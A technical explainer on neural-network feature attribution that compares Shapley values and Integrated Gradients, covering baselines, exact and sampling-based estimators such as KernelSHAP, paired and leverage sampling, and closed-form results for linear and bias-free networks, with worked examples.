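# Closed-form and sampling-based attribution for neural networks

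## What an attribution measures

An attribution divides one output of a neural network among the things that produced it, usually input features such as the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence, or the fields of a loan application. Each feature gets a score, positive if it raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Developers use these scores to debug models, and a doctor or a loan applicant may want them to explain a particular prediction. An attribution can also score a network's internal parts.

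A neural network is a function built in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The last layer produces the output scores, for instance one per class of object, and each attribution is for a single score. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed during attribution.

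The gradient is the list of rates at which the score changes as each input changes. One backward pass computes it, and it can be used as an attribution, but it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows why this matters with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the function's only input receives no attribution, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1.

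The remedy is to compare the input with a baseline, a reference input that stands for the features being absent, such as a black image or a vector of zeros. The attribution then divides up the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline.

### Two definitions

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to split a joint payoff among players. In the version for networks the features are the players. A coalition is a subset S of features that keep their real values while the rest take the baseline's, and the value function v(S) is the network's output for that mixture. Introduce the features one at a time, in some order, and note how much each one changes the output on arrival. The Shapley value of a feature is its average change over all orders:

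$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all n features. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before feature i. SHAP, the best-known use of Shapley values to explain predictions, takes its name from a 2017 paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, has no coalitions. It moves all the features together along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient on the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature travelled:

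$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

For the flat function above this gives x the full credit of 1.

The case for both definitions rests largely on axioms, properties that any sensible attribution ought to have. Five of them matter most:

- Completeness: the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.
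- Null feature: an input that never affects the output gets zero.
- Symmetry: two inputs with interchangeable roles, equal values and equal baselines get equal scores.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, whatever their weights.

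With a fixed baseline, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients satisfy all five.

### One network worked by hand

They can still disagree. One example is the network f = ReLU(2a − b), with a baseline of zero for both inputs. At a = 1 and b = 1, the output is 1.

Across the four coalitions, the output is 0 with neither feature present, ReLU(2) = 2 with a alone, ReLU(−1) = 0 with b alone, and 1 with both. If a is added first, the output rises by 2, and adding b then lowers it by 1. If b is added first, the output stays at 0 because the ReLU cuts off −1 at zero, and adding a then raises it by 1. The Shapley value is the average change over both orders, so it is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 for a and (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5 for b.

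Integrated Gradients integrates along the straight line of points (t, t). On this line 2a − b equals t, which is positive everywhere after the start, so the ReLU stays active. The gradient is 2 for a and −1 for b along the whole line, so the attributions are 2 and −1.

Both pairs sum to 1, and both are exact. They differ only because of one point, b present without a, where the ReLU outputs zero. Half of the orders pass through that point, and the straight line doesn't. More computation can't settle which pair is right, because an attribution is correct only relative to a chosen definition.

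Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) explain in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the two definitions are nevertheless closely related. If we split each feature's change into small equal steps and treat every step as a separate player, the paths given by the random orders cluster more tightly around the straight line as the steps shrink. For a smooth function, the Shapley totals therefore approach Integrated Gradients. In the example, splitting each feature's change in half moves the totals from 1.5 and −0.5 to about 1.67 and −0.67, and smaller steps bring them closer to 2 and −1.

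A further axiom, proportionality, might decide between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. It requires credit to be proportional to the inputs' values if the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero. For the cube of x₁ + x₂ at (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi calculate attributions of 180 and 36 under Integrated Gradients, the same five-to-one ratio as the inputs, against Shapley values of 170 and 46. This favours Integrated Gradients only for those who want proportionality. Discussing a similar disagreement over the minimum of two inputs, Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the preference "somewhat subjective".

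Claims that the axioms single out one method also need care. The 2017 argument for Integrated Gradients borrowed a theorem from the economics of cost sharing. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that the borrowed results assume functions that never decrease and attributions that are never negative. Networks routinely break both assumptions. For example, ReLU(2a − b) can fall as b rises. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repaired the result with different sets of axioms, one of which includes proportionality. They also note that Integrated Gradients is sometimes undefined. This happens for max(x₁, x₂) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), because the function has no gradient anywhere on the straight line joining those points.

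### What it means for a feature to be absent

The attributions in the example depend heavily on the choice of a zero baseline. With the baseline at a = 0, b = 1, both definitions attribute 1 to a and 0 to b, because b no longer changes. Sundararajan and Najmi see a use for this. An applicant who wants to know what to do about a refused loan learns little from an attribution to age, and a baseline with the applicant's own age removes it.

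A poorly chosen baseline can make attributions misleading. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 24 algorithms, describes a linear model with gender among its inputs and a baseline of zeros. Being male gets an attribution of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model where men are coded as 1. The result depends on the coding because zero stands for one of the genders and is not a neutral value.

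For that reason many people replace the single baseline with background data, a set of real records. The value of a coalition is then the network's average output when the absent features take their values from each record in turn. This is the marginal, or interventional, value function. The attributions sum to the network's output for the input being explained minus its average output over the records, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) sets out. Each attribution equals the average of the Shapley values computed with each record as the single baseline.

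Filling in absent features from background data without regard to the present ones creates combinations that never occur, such as a very tall person with a toddler's weight. The alternative, the conditional expectation, averages the output only over cases that are plausible given the known features.

Using background data and using the conditional expectation can give very different results, as the ReLU example shows. Suppose the background data has two equally common records, (0, 0) and (1, 1), so that a and b are always equal. The average output is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the features. With background data, the coalition containing only a has the value 1.5, the average of f(1, 0) = 2 and f(1, 1) = 1, and the coalition containing only b has the value 0.5. Under the conditional expectation, both coalitions have the value 1, because knowing either feature reveals the other.

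| Definition, for ReLU(2a − b) at (1, 1) | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, zero baseline | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Shapley, baseline (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley, background data | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shapley, conditional expectation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The network subtracts b, yet b gets a positive score in the last row. The arithmetic is correct. The score is positive because, in these data, a tends to be higher when b = 1.

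The conditional choice also costs the null-feature property, at least as a statement about the network. Sundararajan and Najmi take the function y² and data in which nearly all the records have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, with a rare record at x = 5, y = 5. At that rare point the output exceeds the average by about 22.5, and the conditional Shapley value gives half of it, 11.25, to x, which does not appear in the function at all. They found the same thing in a linear model of diabetes progression: seven of its ten inputs had no effect on the output, and all the same they received non-zero conditional scores. (Their companion example, a failure of linearity, is weaker. It depends on leaving the unused variable out of the game in one calculation and including it in another.)

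Conditional attribution can credit a feature that the model does not use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) think whether this is a defect depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it received conditional credit because it correlates with the inputs. Such credit could be what someone wants when checking whether a model relies on a protected characteristic through proxies.

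They then tried both versions on two tasks. The first used a model of loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set them to their averages one after another in that order, and tracked the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster with the background-data ranking. This was almost certain in advance, because for a linear score the background-data Shapley value is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average. The second task was to find the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated drug response. The conditional version recovered more of them, because it spread credit over correlated genes that the fitted model had happened to drop.

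The field has not settled on a convention. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) described the marginal version as dominant in recent work and in the most common software, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) called the conditional version standard. Even within the marginal version, changing the set of background records changes the quantity being estimated. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) makes this point about programs that compress the background data to save time. Such programs may produce good estimates of a different quantity from the one the user intended.

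### The number of coalitions

Each feature is either in a coalition or out of it, so n features have 2ⁿ coalitions, and the Shapley formula gives each one some weight. Two features need four values, as above, ten need 1,024, and thirty need more than a billion. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit of exact enumeration at around 20 features. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and its number of coalitions has 3,011 digits. With background data, the network also has to run once per record for every coalition.

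Two broad kinds of method avoid this. A sampling-based method runs the network on a random selection of coalitions or orders and estimates the average, so its result varies between runs. A closed-form method uses a fixed formula, or a fixed number of passes through the network, and makes no random draws.

Some closed-form methods are exact. For a linear model with coefficients βᵢ, the Shapley value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the feature's baseline value or its average over the background data. Computing it takes one multiplication per feature instead of 2ⁿ model runs.

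Other closed-form methods are analytic approximations, which return the same answer every time but not exactly the one the definition requires. DeepSHAP, for example, applies Shapley-style rules layer by layer instead of to the network as a whole. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of the product x₁x₂x₃ when all three inputs go from 0 to 1. The Shapley values are a third each. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first and then by x₃, the layered calculation gives a quarter, a quarter and a half. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, x₁ gets the half. This dependence on the order of multiplication also violates implementation invariance.

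An analytic approximation has bias but no variance, while a sampling method has variance and often little or no bias. Chen and colleagues classify 24 algorithms by bias and variance. Of the five designed for deep networks, only one has neither, and it works only on networks with a single hidden layer and a special architecture.

Integrated Gradients fits this scheme a little awkwardly. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, 20 to 300 of them according to Sundararajan and colleagues. This counts as closed-form because it uses no random draws, but the sum's accuracy depends on the spacing of the points, although one point is enough for ReLU(2a − b).

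### Three questions for the evidence

Evidence about attributions comes in several kinds, and much of the confusion in the literature comes from using one kind to answer another's question.

The accuracy of an attribution is how close the computed number comes to the quantity it is supposed to estimate. Measuring it requires an exact value, or a very compute-intensive estimate, under the same definition and the same value function. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values define attribution differently, so comparing them doesn't measure the accuracy of either.

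How well an attribution describes the network is usually called its faithfulness. The 11.25 assigned to x in the function y² was accurate but misleading as a description of that function. Tests of faithfulness typically remove the features with the highest scores and measure the change in output. If the output drops, the attribution may have found the features that matter, or the drop may have occurred only because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues recognized this problem early and found no empirical test that could separate the two explanations, so they turned to axioms.

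Only people doing a task can show whether an attribution helps them do it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the problems start with the underlying cooperative game, whose solution does not match what people expect of an explanation.

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) studied all three questions using eight versions of the Shapley value and 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Their fast estimates came close to a compute-intensive reference calculation for each version. The versions differed on tests of faithfulness, and none was best on every measure. No version made reviewers' decisions more accurate than having no explanation, though the explanations did make reviewers more confident.

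## How sampling estimates attributions, and with what error

A Shapley value is an average over all orders of the features, so the simplest estimate is an average over a sample of those orders. Permutation sampling draws a random order, starts from the baseline, and switches the features to their real values one at a time in that order, running the network after each switch. Each feature's score is the mean change in output caused by its switch across the sampled orders.

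One pass through an order gives every feature a score. With n features, a pass takes n − 1 new runs of the network, because the outputs at the baseline and at the full input are the same for every order. The changes in output always sum to the difference between those two outputs, so completeness holds exactly even after a single order, and checking the sum of the attributions cannot detect sampling error.

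### The size of the error

In the ReLU(2a − b) example with a zero baseline, a random order gives feature a either 2 or 1, with equal probability. Every draw differs from the Shapley value of 1.5 by 0.5, so the standard deviation σ of a single draw is 0.5.

The error of an average over m draws follows from two facts about variance. The variances of independent draws add up, and dividing a quantity by m divides its variance by m²:

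$$\operatorname{Var}\Bigl(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} X_k\Bigr)=\frac{m\sigma^2}{m^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{m},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Reducing the standard error, 0.5/√m, to 0.01 takes 2,500 sampled orders. Even then, about a third of the estimates would be off by more than 0.01, and bringing 95% of them within that distance would take about 9,600 orders. Each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many. Sampling is unnecessary for a network with only two possible orders, but the same rule applies to one with thirty features, where only σ and the computation per order differ.

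A program can also draw one background record at random with each order and use it as the baseline, instead of averaging over all the records at every step. This adds a second source of randomness. With the two records from the earlier example, the contribution of a is 2 or 1 when the baseline is (0, 0) and 0 when it is (1, 1). The average is still the correct 0.75, but the standard deviation rises to 0.83, so the same precision now requires 6,875 draws.

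### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, replaces the orders with a regression. It approximates the value of a coalition by a sum: the output at the baseline plus one coefficient φᵢ for every feature present. By a theorem from 1988, the best-fitting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, provided that they satisfy completeness and that the squared error for each coalition S counts with the weight

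$$w(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

where |S| is the number of features in S. In the example only the coalitions {a} and {b} enter the fit, with equal weights and with values 2 and 0. Completeness makes b's coefficient 1 − φₐ, so the fit minimises (2 − φₐ)² + (1 − φₐ)². The minimum is at φₐ = 1.5.

The full regression still needs all 2ⁿ coalitions. KernelSHAP saves time by drawing coalitions at random, with probability proportional to w(S), and fitting only those. With ten features, a particular coalition of one or nine features is 70 times as likely to be drawn as a particular coalition of five. Each model run then helps estimate every feature's score, whereas a run in permutation sampling is used to calculate the changes for only two features.

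KernelSHAP is harder to analyze than permutation sampling. An estimator is unbiased if it is right on average, and consistent if it converges to the right value as the sample grows. Permutation sampling is both. KernelSHAP is consistent, but its solution multiplies one random quantity by the inverse of another, so its estimates may not average to the right value. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) derived an unbiased version by calculating one of the two quantities exactly. They ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from a census income dataset. The original had almost no bias and much lower variance than the unbiased version, so they recommended keeping it.

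Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, showed that KernelSHAP cannot be strictly unbiased, because a random sample sometimes contains too few distinct coalitions to determine the coefficients. They also proved that its error shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, which Covert and Lee had only conjectured. Their formula for the spread of the estimates matched simulations of a four-feature example when at least 256 coalitions were sampled. Their convergence proof applies in the limit of large samples. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (2025) gave the first guarantee for KernelSHAP with finite samples.

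### Expected Gradients

Integrated Gradients has a sampling version too. With background data as the reference, the definition calls for an average over the records and, for each record, over the points on the line from it to the input. Expected Gradients, which Gabriel Erion and colleagues proposed in 2019, draws both at random:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i=\mathbb{E}_{x',\,t}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

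Here x′ is a random record and t is a random number between 0 and 1. Each draw takes one gradient calculation and scores all the features, however many there are. But the method needs access to gradients, which you usually can't get from a model behind a web service.

With the records (0, 0) and (1, 1), a draw attributes 2 to a if it picks the first record and 0 if it picks the second. The average and standard deviation are both 1, so a standard error of 0.01 requires 10,000 draws. The position on the line makes no difference here, because the gradient is constant between (0, 0) and (1, 1). It would matter for a record at (0, 1), because the ReLU is off for the first half of that line and on for the second. A draw would then attribute either 0 or 2 to a, although the correct attribution for that baseline is 1.

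The attributions from a single draw of Expected Gradients need not sum to the change in output. They approach completeness only as more draws are averaged, so a gap between their sum and the change in output is a useful sign that the sample is still too small.

### Pairing each draw with its opposite

In the example, drawing an order together with its reverse removes the error. Feature a gets the value 2 in one order and 1 in the other, so the average is always 1.5. These are the only possible orders with two features, but the method also removes the error with any number of features, as long as they interact at most in pairs.

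The value function can be written as a sum of effects. For ReLU(2a − b) at (1, 1), a alone adds 2, b alone adds 0, and having both present adds a further −1. When features are added one at a time, the joint effect of a pair goes entirely to the member added second. Reversing the order gives it to the other member, so averaging the two orders gives each member half. This matches the Shapley share, because each member of a pair comes second in half of all orders. So a gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and b gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

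The SHAP software manual had stated this property without proof, and Mayer and Wüthrich proved it in 2025. They also proved a counterpart for KernelSHAP. If n features interact at most in pairs, any n − 1 linearly independent coalitions, each with its complement (the coalition of all the remaining features), give the exact Shapley values. For thirty features, that means 58 coalitions instead of more than a billion.

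Averaging an order with its reverse is no longer exact when the network has three-way interactions. In the earlier example of the product x₁x₂x₃, the Shapley values are 1/3 each, but the output appears only when the last feature is added. Averaging an order with its reverse therefore gives 1/2 each to the first and last features and 0 to the middle one. Pairing still helps, since the estimate from one pair has half the variance of the estimate from two independent orders, but the result again depends on which order is drawn. This gives a quick test for interactions beyond pairs, which must be present if two different orders, each averaged with its reverse, give different scores.

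Unlike KernelSHAP, permutation sampling keeps noise from one group of features out of the estimates for features that don't interact with that group. Mayer and Wüthrich built a function of five features in which the first two never interact with the other three. A single order with its reverse gave the first two their exact values, while paired KernelSHAP with 100 random draws estimated −0.859 for the first feature instead of −0.815. The single pair of orders was badly wrong among the other three features, however, giving 1.48 for a feature whose true value is 0.60. It also takes about 2n model runs, while a pair of coalitions takes two. In a ten-feature test, permutation sampling was more accurate per pair, but KernelSHAP was more accurate per run.

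### Why pairing works in general

Most networks have interactions among three or more features, and pairing improves estimates for them too. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) arrived at an explanation in *PolySHAP* while trying to improve the regression itself. They extended KernelSHAP's sum with terms for features that act together and, after the fit, split each joint term's coefficient equally among its members. In the example, the fitted coefficients are 2 for a, 0 for b and −1 for the two together, so the split again gives 1.5 for a and −0.5 for b.

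They then found that with paired coalitions, plain KernelSHAP returns exactly the same Shapley estimates as the regression with two-feature terms. This holds for any value function, as long as the sample is large enough to fit those terms. The 2025 result is a special case, because a regression with all two-feature terms perfectly fits a function with only pairwise interactions.

PolySHAP can therefore improve on paired KernelSHAP only by including terms of three or more features. There are 4,060 three-feature terms for thirty features and 34,220 for sixty. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco tested the method on 15 models with between 8 and 101 features. Three-feature terms brought clear gains on several of the smaller problems. With sixty or more features, there were only enough runs to include a small share of these terms, and the gains were modest.

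Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explained the pattern. Write Sᶜ for the complement of S. Any value function is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}$$

The even part has the same value for a coalition and its complement. Suppose feature i joins coalition S in some order. In the reverse order, i joins the features that originally came after it, and its change under the even part has the same size but the opposite sign. The two changes cancel, so the even part contributes nothing to any Shapley value, though it does add noise to a random sample. Pairing each order with its reverse cancels that noise within each pair and leaves only the half-difference v_odd to estimate. *Adalina* (2026) also derives this identity.

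By the same argument, pairing is a waste when the function is purely odd apart from a constant. One example is a majority vote, where the output is 1 if at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise. The feature in the middle of the order always tips the vote, and it is still in the middle when the order is reversed. The second half of each pair therefore repeats the first and doubles the number of runs. Mayer and Wüthrich's proof that pairing reduces KernelSHAP's variance doesn't rule such cases out, because it compares m pairs with m single coalitions, which take half as many runs. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues found unpaired sampling less accurate on every dataset in their comparison, so in practice the even part seems to be large enough for pairing to help.

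### Better draws and better surrogates

LeverageSHAP uses KernelSHAP's regression but samples coalitions by leverage score, which measures how strongly a coalition's row can influence the fit. The score equals one divided by the number of coalitions of the same size, so LeverageSHAP chooses a size at random, with all sizes equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. With ten features, coalitions of one or nine features make up 39% of KernelSHAP's draws and 22% of LeverageSHAP's. LeverageSHAP corrects the weights to keep the regression's target the same.

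Christopher Musco and R. Teal Witter proved in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) that on the order of n log n coalitions are enough for the method to produce a fit nearly as good as the best possible sum of single-feature effects. If even the best sum approximates the network's value function poorly, a nearly optimal fit can still leave large errors in the Shapley estimates.

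The third improvement replaces the sum with a more flexible surrogate, a simpler function that imitates the value function. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, started from an estimator that uses every sampled coalition for every feature. For each feature, it adds the suitably weighted outputs of the coalitions that contain the feature and subtracts those of the rest. The estimator's noise depends on the size of the outputs, so adding 100 to every output of a network makes the estimates far noisier, even though it changes no Shapley value.

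Linearity offers a way around this. For any surrogate f,

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f)$$

The program calculates the first term exactly and samples only the second, so the noise depends on how far f is from v. TreeMSR uses a collection of decision trees as the surrogate, because trees can represent interactions and the program can calculate their Shapley values quickly without sampling.

The correction needs care, because trees fit the coalitions in their training sample too well. Their errors there look small, and a correction based on those errors is too weak. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the sample into ten parts, train on nine and correct with the tenth, and repeat this for each part in turn. That makes the estimate unbiased. Training once on the whole sample was 2.6 to 9.9 times faster, but its error was typically 1.8 times as large. (With a linear surrogate the correction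 from the whole sample is exactly zero, and the method turns into LeverageSHAP.)

TreeMSR needs enough runs to train its trees, and with very few it is less accurate than KernelSHAP. The tests also favor it somewhat. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco point out that the tabular-data models in their comparison were made of trees, which a tree surrogate can imitate easily.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues combined these ideas in OddSHAP, a method based on their analysis. It uses trees to find the most important interactions, then runs a paired regression with only the odd ones. With 10,000 coalitions and roughly 1,000 regression terms, its error was at most a sixth of the error without interaction terms on every problem they report. Adding many more terms increased the error again because the regression began to fit noise.

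### What sampling offers, and where it struggles

Apart from Expected Gradients, these methods require only running the model on altered inputs. They work the same way for a neural network, a collection of trees or a remote service, and with any value function. Most are unbiased or at least consistent, so a user who doubts a score can use more computation to get closer to the correct value.

The error can also be measured without knowing the right answer. Running the estimator twenty times with fresh draws shows how much its results vary. Covert and Lee avoid repeated runs by estimating the variance as the sample grows, which lets a program stop once the variance is low enough and forecast how many more draws it needs. Programs that never draw the same coalition twice need different formulas because their draws are not independent. For these, *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling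 without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) develops two versions of the bootstrap, a technique that estimates variance by resampling the sample. These methods do not detect bias or a badly chosen baseline.

Rare outcomes can also make the error estimate too low. Suppose a network outputs 1 only if all of its 20 features are present, and 0 otherwise. Each feature's Shapley value is 0.05, but each random order gives 1 to the last feature and 0 to the other 19. After ten orders, there is a 60% chance that a given feature has never come last, in which case its estimated score and estimated error are both 0. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true score takes 1,900 orders. If an effect appears in only one draw in a thousand, for instance because it depends on a rare background record, the same relative precision takes about 100,000 draws.

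Sampling also takes more model runs when there are more features. A single order over the 10,000 pixels of a small image takes 9,999 runs, and KernelSHAP needs at least about as many coalitions as there are features before its regression has a unique solution. Chen and colleagues compared estimators on tree models with 10, 79 and 280 features. Paired KernelSHAP converged fastest with 10 and 79 features. With 280, the fastest were adaptive methods, which estimate each feature separately and draw more samples for those with noisy scores. This is probably because many of the 280 features hardly mattered, and an adaptive method soon stops using runs on them. When they added 100 useless features to the ten-feature problem, the adaptive methods' performance worsened least.

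Strong interactions are the hardest to avoid, because they increase σ and also make every surrogate less accurate. They appear to be a particular problem for neural networks. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues compared OddSHAP with a method that assumes no interactions among five or more features. On a tree model for breast cancer data, that method's error was less than a sixth of OddSHAP's. Its error was 35 times OddSHAP's on a neural network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, and 41 times OddSHAP's on one that classifies images. A direct estimate of the interactions confirmed that this was because those of fifth order and above were negligible in the trees but substantial in the networks.

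## Networks whose attributions have an exact formula

Sampling methods run the network without using its structure. For some structures, the average they estimate can be replaced with a formula, because most of its terms are equal, are zero, or follow a pattern that is easy to sum.

### Linear and additive models

In a linear model, f(x) = c + Σ wᵢxᵢ, switching feature i from its baseline x′ᵢ to its actual value xᵢ changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) whatever the other features are, so this is the feature's Shapley value. The gradient for feature i is wᵢ everywhere, so Integrated Gradients averages a constant and gives the same value. Occlusion, which resets one feature to its baseline and records the drop in output, also gives this value. With a baseline of zero, all three methods reduce to gradient times input, wᵢxᵢ.

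Most of this agreement holds in an additive model, which sums a separate curve fᵢ(xᵢ) for each feature. Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and occlusion all give feature i the change in its own curve, fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ). Gradient times input no longer agrees, because the slope of a curve at one point does not determine this change. Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, point out that such a model produces its exact Shapley values with each prediction. But it cannot represent interactions between features, which makes it a poor choice for images.

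Integrated Gradients also has a formula for a single nonlinear unit H(w·x) with any baseline x′, restated in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026). The gradient of such a unit is always parallel to w, so each feature's share of the change in output is proportional to wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). For ReLU(2a − b) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), these products are 2 and −1. They sum to 1, which equals the change in output, so they are also the attributions. The formula fails when a second layer is added, because the first-layer units switch on and off at different points on the line from x′ to x, which changes the gradient's direction.

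### Networks without biases

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, identified a large class of deep networks in which the gradient changes along the line in a predictable way. A function F is homogeneous of degree k if F(cx) = cᵏF(x) for every positive number c. Write ∂ᵢF for the derivative of F with respect to its i-th input. Differentiating both sides of the definition with respect to xᵢ gives

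$$c\,\partial_iF(cx)=c^k\,\partial_iF(x),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \partial_iF(cx)=c^{k-1}\,\partial_iF(x)$$

The gradient anywhere on the line from zero to x is therefore the gradient at x times a known factor, and the factor is all that remains inside the integral:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=x_i\int_0^1\partial_iF(tx)\,dt=x_i\,\partial_iF(x)\int_0^1t^{k-1}\,dt=\frac{1}{k}\,x_i\,\partial_iF(x)$$

The function (x₁ + x₂)³ is homogeneous of degree 3. At (5, 1), both partial derivatives are 3 × 6² = 108, so the formula attributes 5 × 108/3 = 180 to x₁ and 1 × 108/3 = 36 to x₂. Sundararajan and Najmi calculated the same values.

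An ordinary ReLU network almost has this property, with k = 1. Doubling a layer's input doubles its weighted sums, and this doubles the ReLU's output, since ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z). The same is true of max pooling and average pooling, which image networks use to summarize neighbouring values. Only the bias, the constant that a layer adds to each weighted sum, stays the same when the input doubles. If every bias is zero, then F(cx) = cF(x), and Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline equals input times gradient, which one backward pass computes exactly. ReLU(2a − b) has no bias, so a single point on the line was enough for it.

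Biases allow the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to rise and then level off. A bias-free network cannot do this, because its output along any ray from the origin is proportional to the distance from the origin.

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) shows that gradient times input leaves out the effect of the biases in a ReLU network. Near any given input, the network is a linear map plus a constant, so its output equals the sum of gradient times input over all features plus a term for the combined effect of the biases. This identity is older than the paper, which confirmed it on the image network AlexNet to within rounding error. For the flat function at x = 2, the gradient part is 0 and the bias term is 1. Removing the biases removes that term, but the network then has to learn its task without it.

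### How well bias-free networks perform

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers, each with and without biases, on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Top-5 accuracy is the percentage of test images whose correct category gets one of the network's five highest scores. The gap is the average relative difference between gradient times input and numerically computed Integrated Gradients.

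| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Gap, with biases | Gap, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

The gaps without biases come from numerical integration error, since the formula is exact. The gaps with biases show that gradient times input is a very poor substitute for Integrated Gradients in an ordinary network. Hesse and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, which is fair for the first two networks, but for ResNet-50 the error rate rises from 7.44% to 8.88%, about one fifth more errors.

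They developed the method for training with attribution priors, where speed matters most because the attributions have to be recomputed at every step. An attribution prior is a penalty that steers a network towards attributions with some desired property. They tested the method by training a small network to predict who would be alive ten years later, using a health survey of 13,000 people with 118 yes-or-no attributes. The prior favoured attributions concentrated on few features, which helps when data are scarce, and each of the 200 training runs used only 100 people.

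The bias-free network beat every other method that used one gradient per step. Expected Gradients needed about 32 reference samples to match it and did slightly better with more. Hesse and colleagues attribute that small advantage to their own method's fixed baseline and lack of biases. But they estimate that training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 32 reference samples would take about 130 times as long as with the one-pass formula.

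Because the baseline is fixed at zero, features with values near zero tend to get low scores even if they matter. Moving the baseline invalidates the formula. For example, for ReLU(2a − b) with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 1), multiplying the gradient by the change in the input gives a score of 2 to a, while Integrated Gradients gives it 1.

Multiplying every input to a bias-free network by the same positive number, such as one half, also never changes which class gets the highest score. This helped on images, where lowering the contrast sharply reduced the accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet but did not affect the bias-free version. It could be a serious defect on other data, where the overall scale may matter for choosing the class.

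### Shapley values as shared dividends

Homogeneity gives a formula only for Integrated Gradients. The Shapley values of ReLU(2a − b) are still 1.5 and −0.5, and a formula for Shapley values must be derived from the interactions between features.

The effects that explained paired sampling, 2 for a alone, 0 for b alone and −1 for the pair, are examples of Harsanyi dividends, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1963. The dividend of a coalition is what it adds beyond the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it:

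$$I(S)=v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{L\subsetneq S}I(L),\qquad I(\varnothing)=0$$

The equal split of a pair's joint effect extends to coalitions of any size. In a random order, the dividend of S enters the output when the last member of S arrives, and each member is equally likely to be last. Adding up the equal shares gives the Shapley value:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

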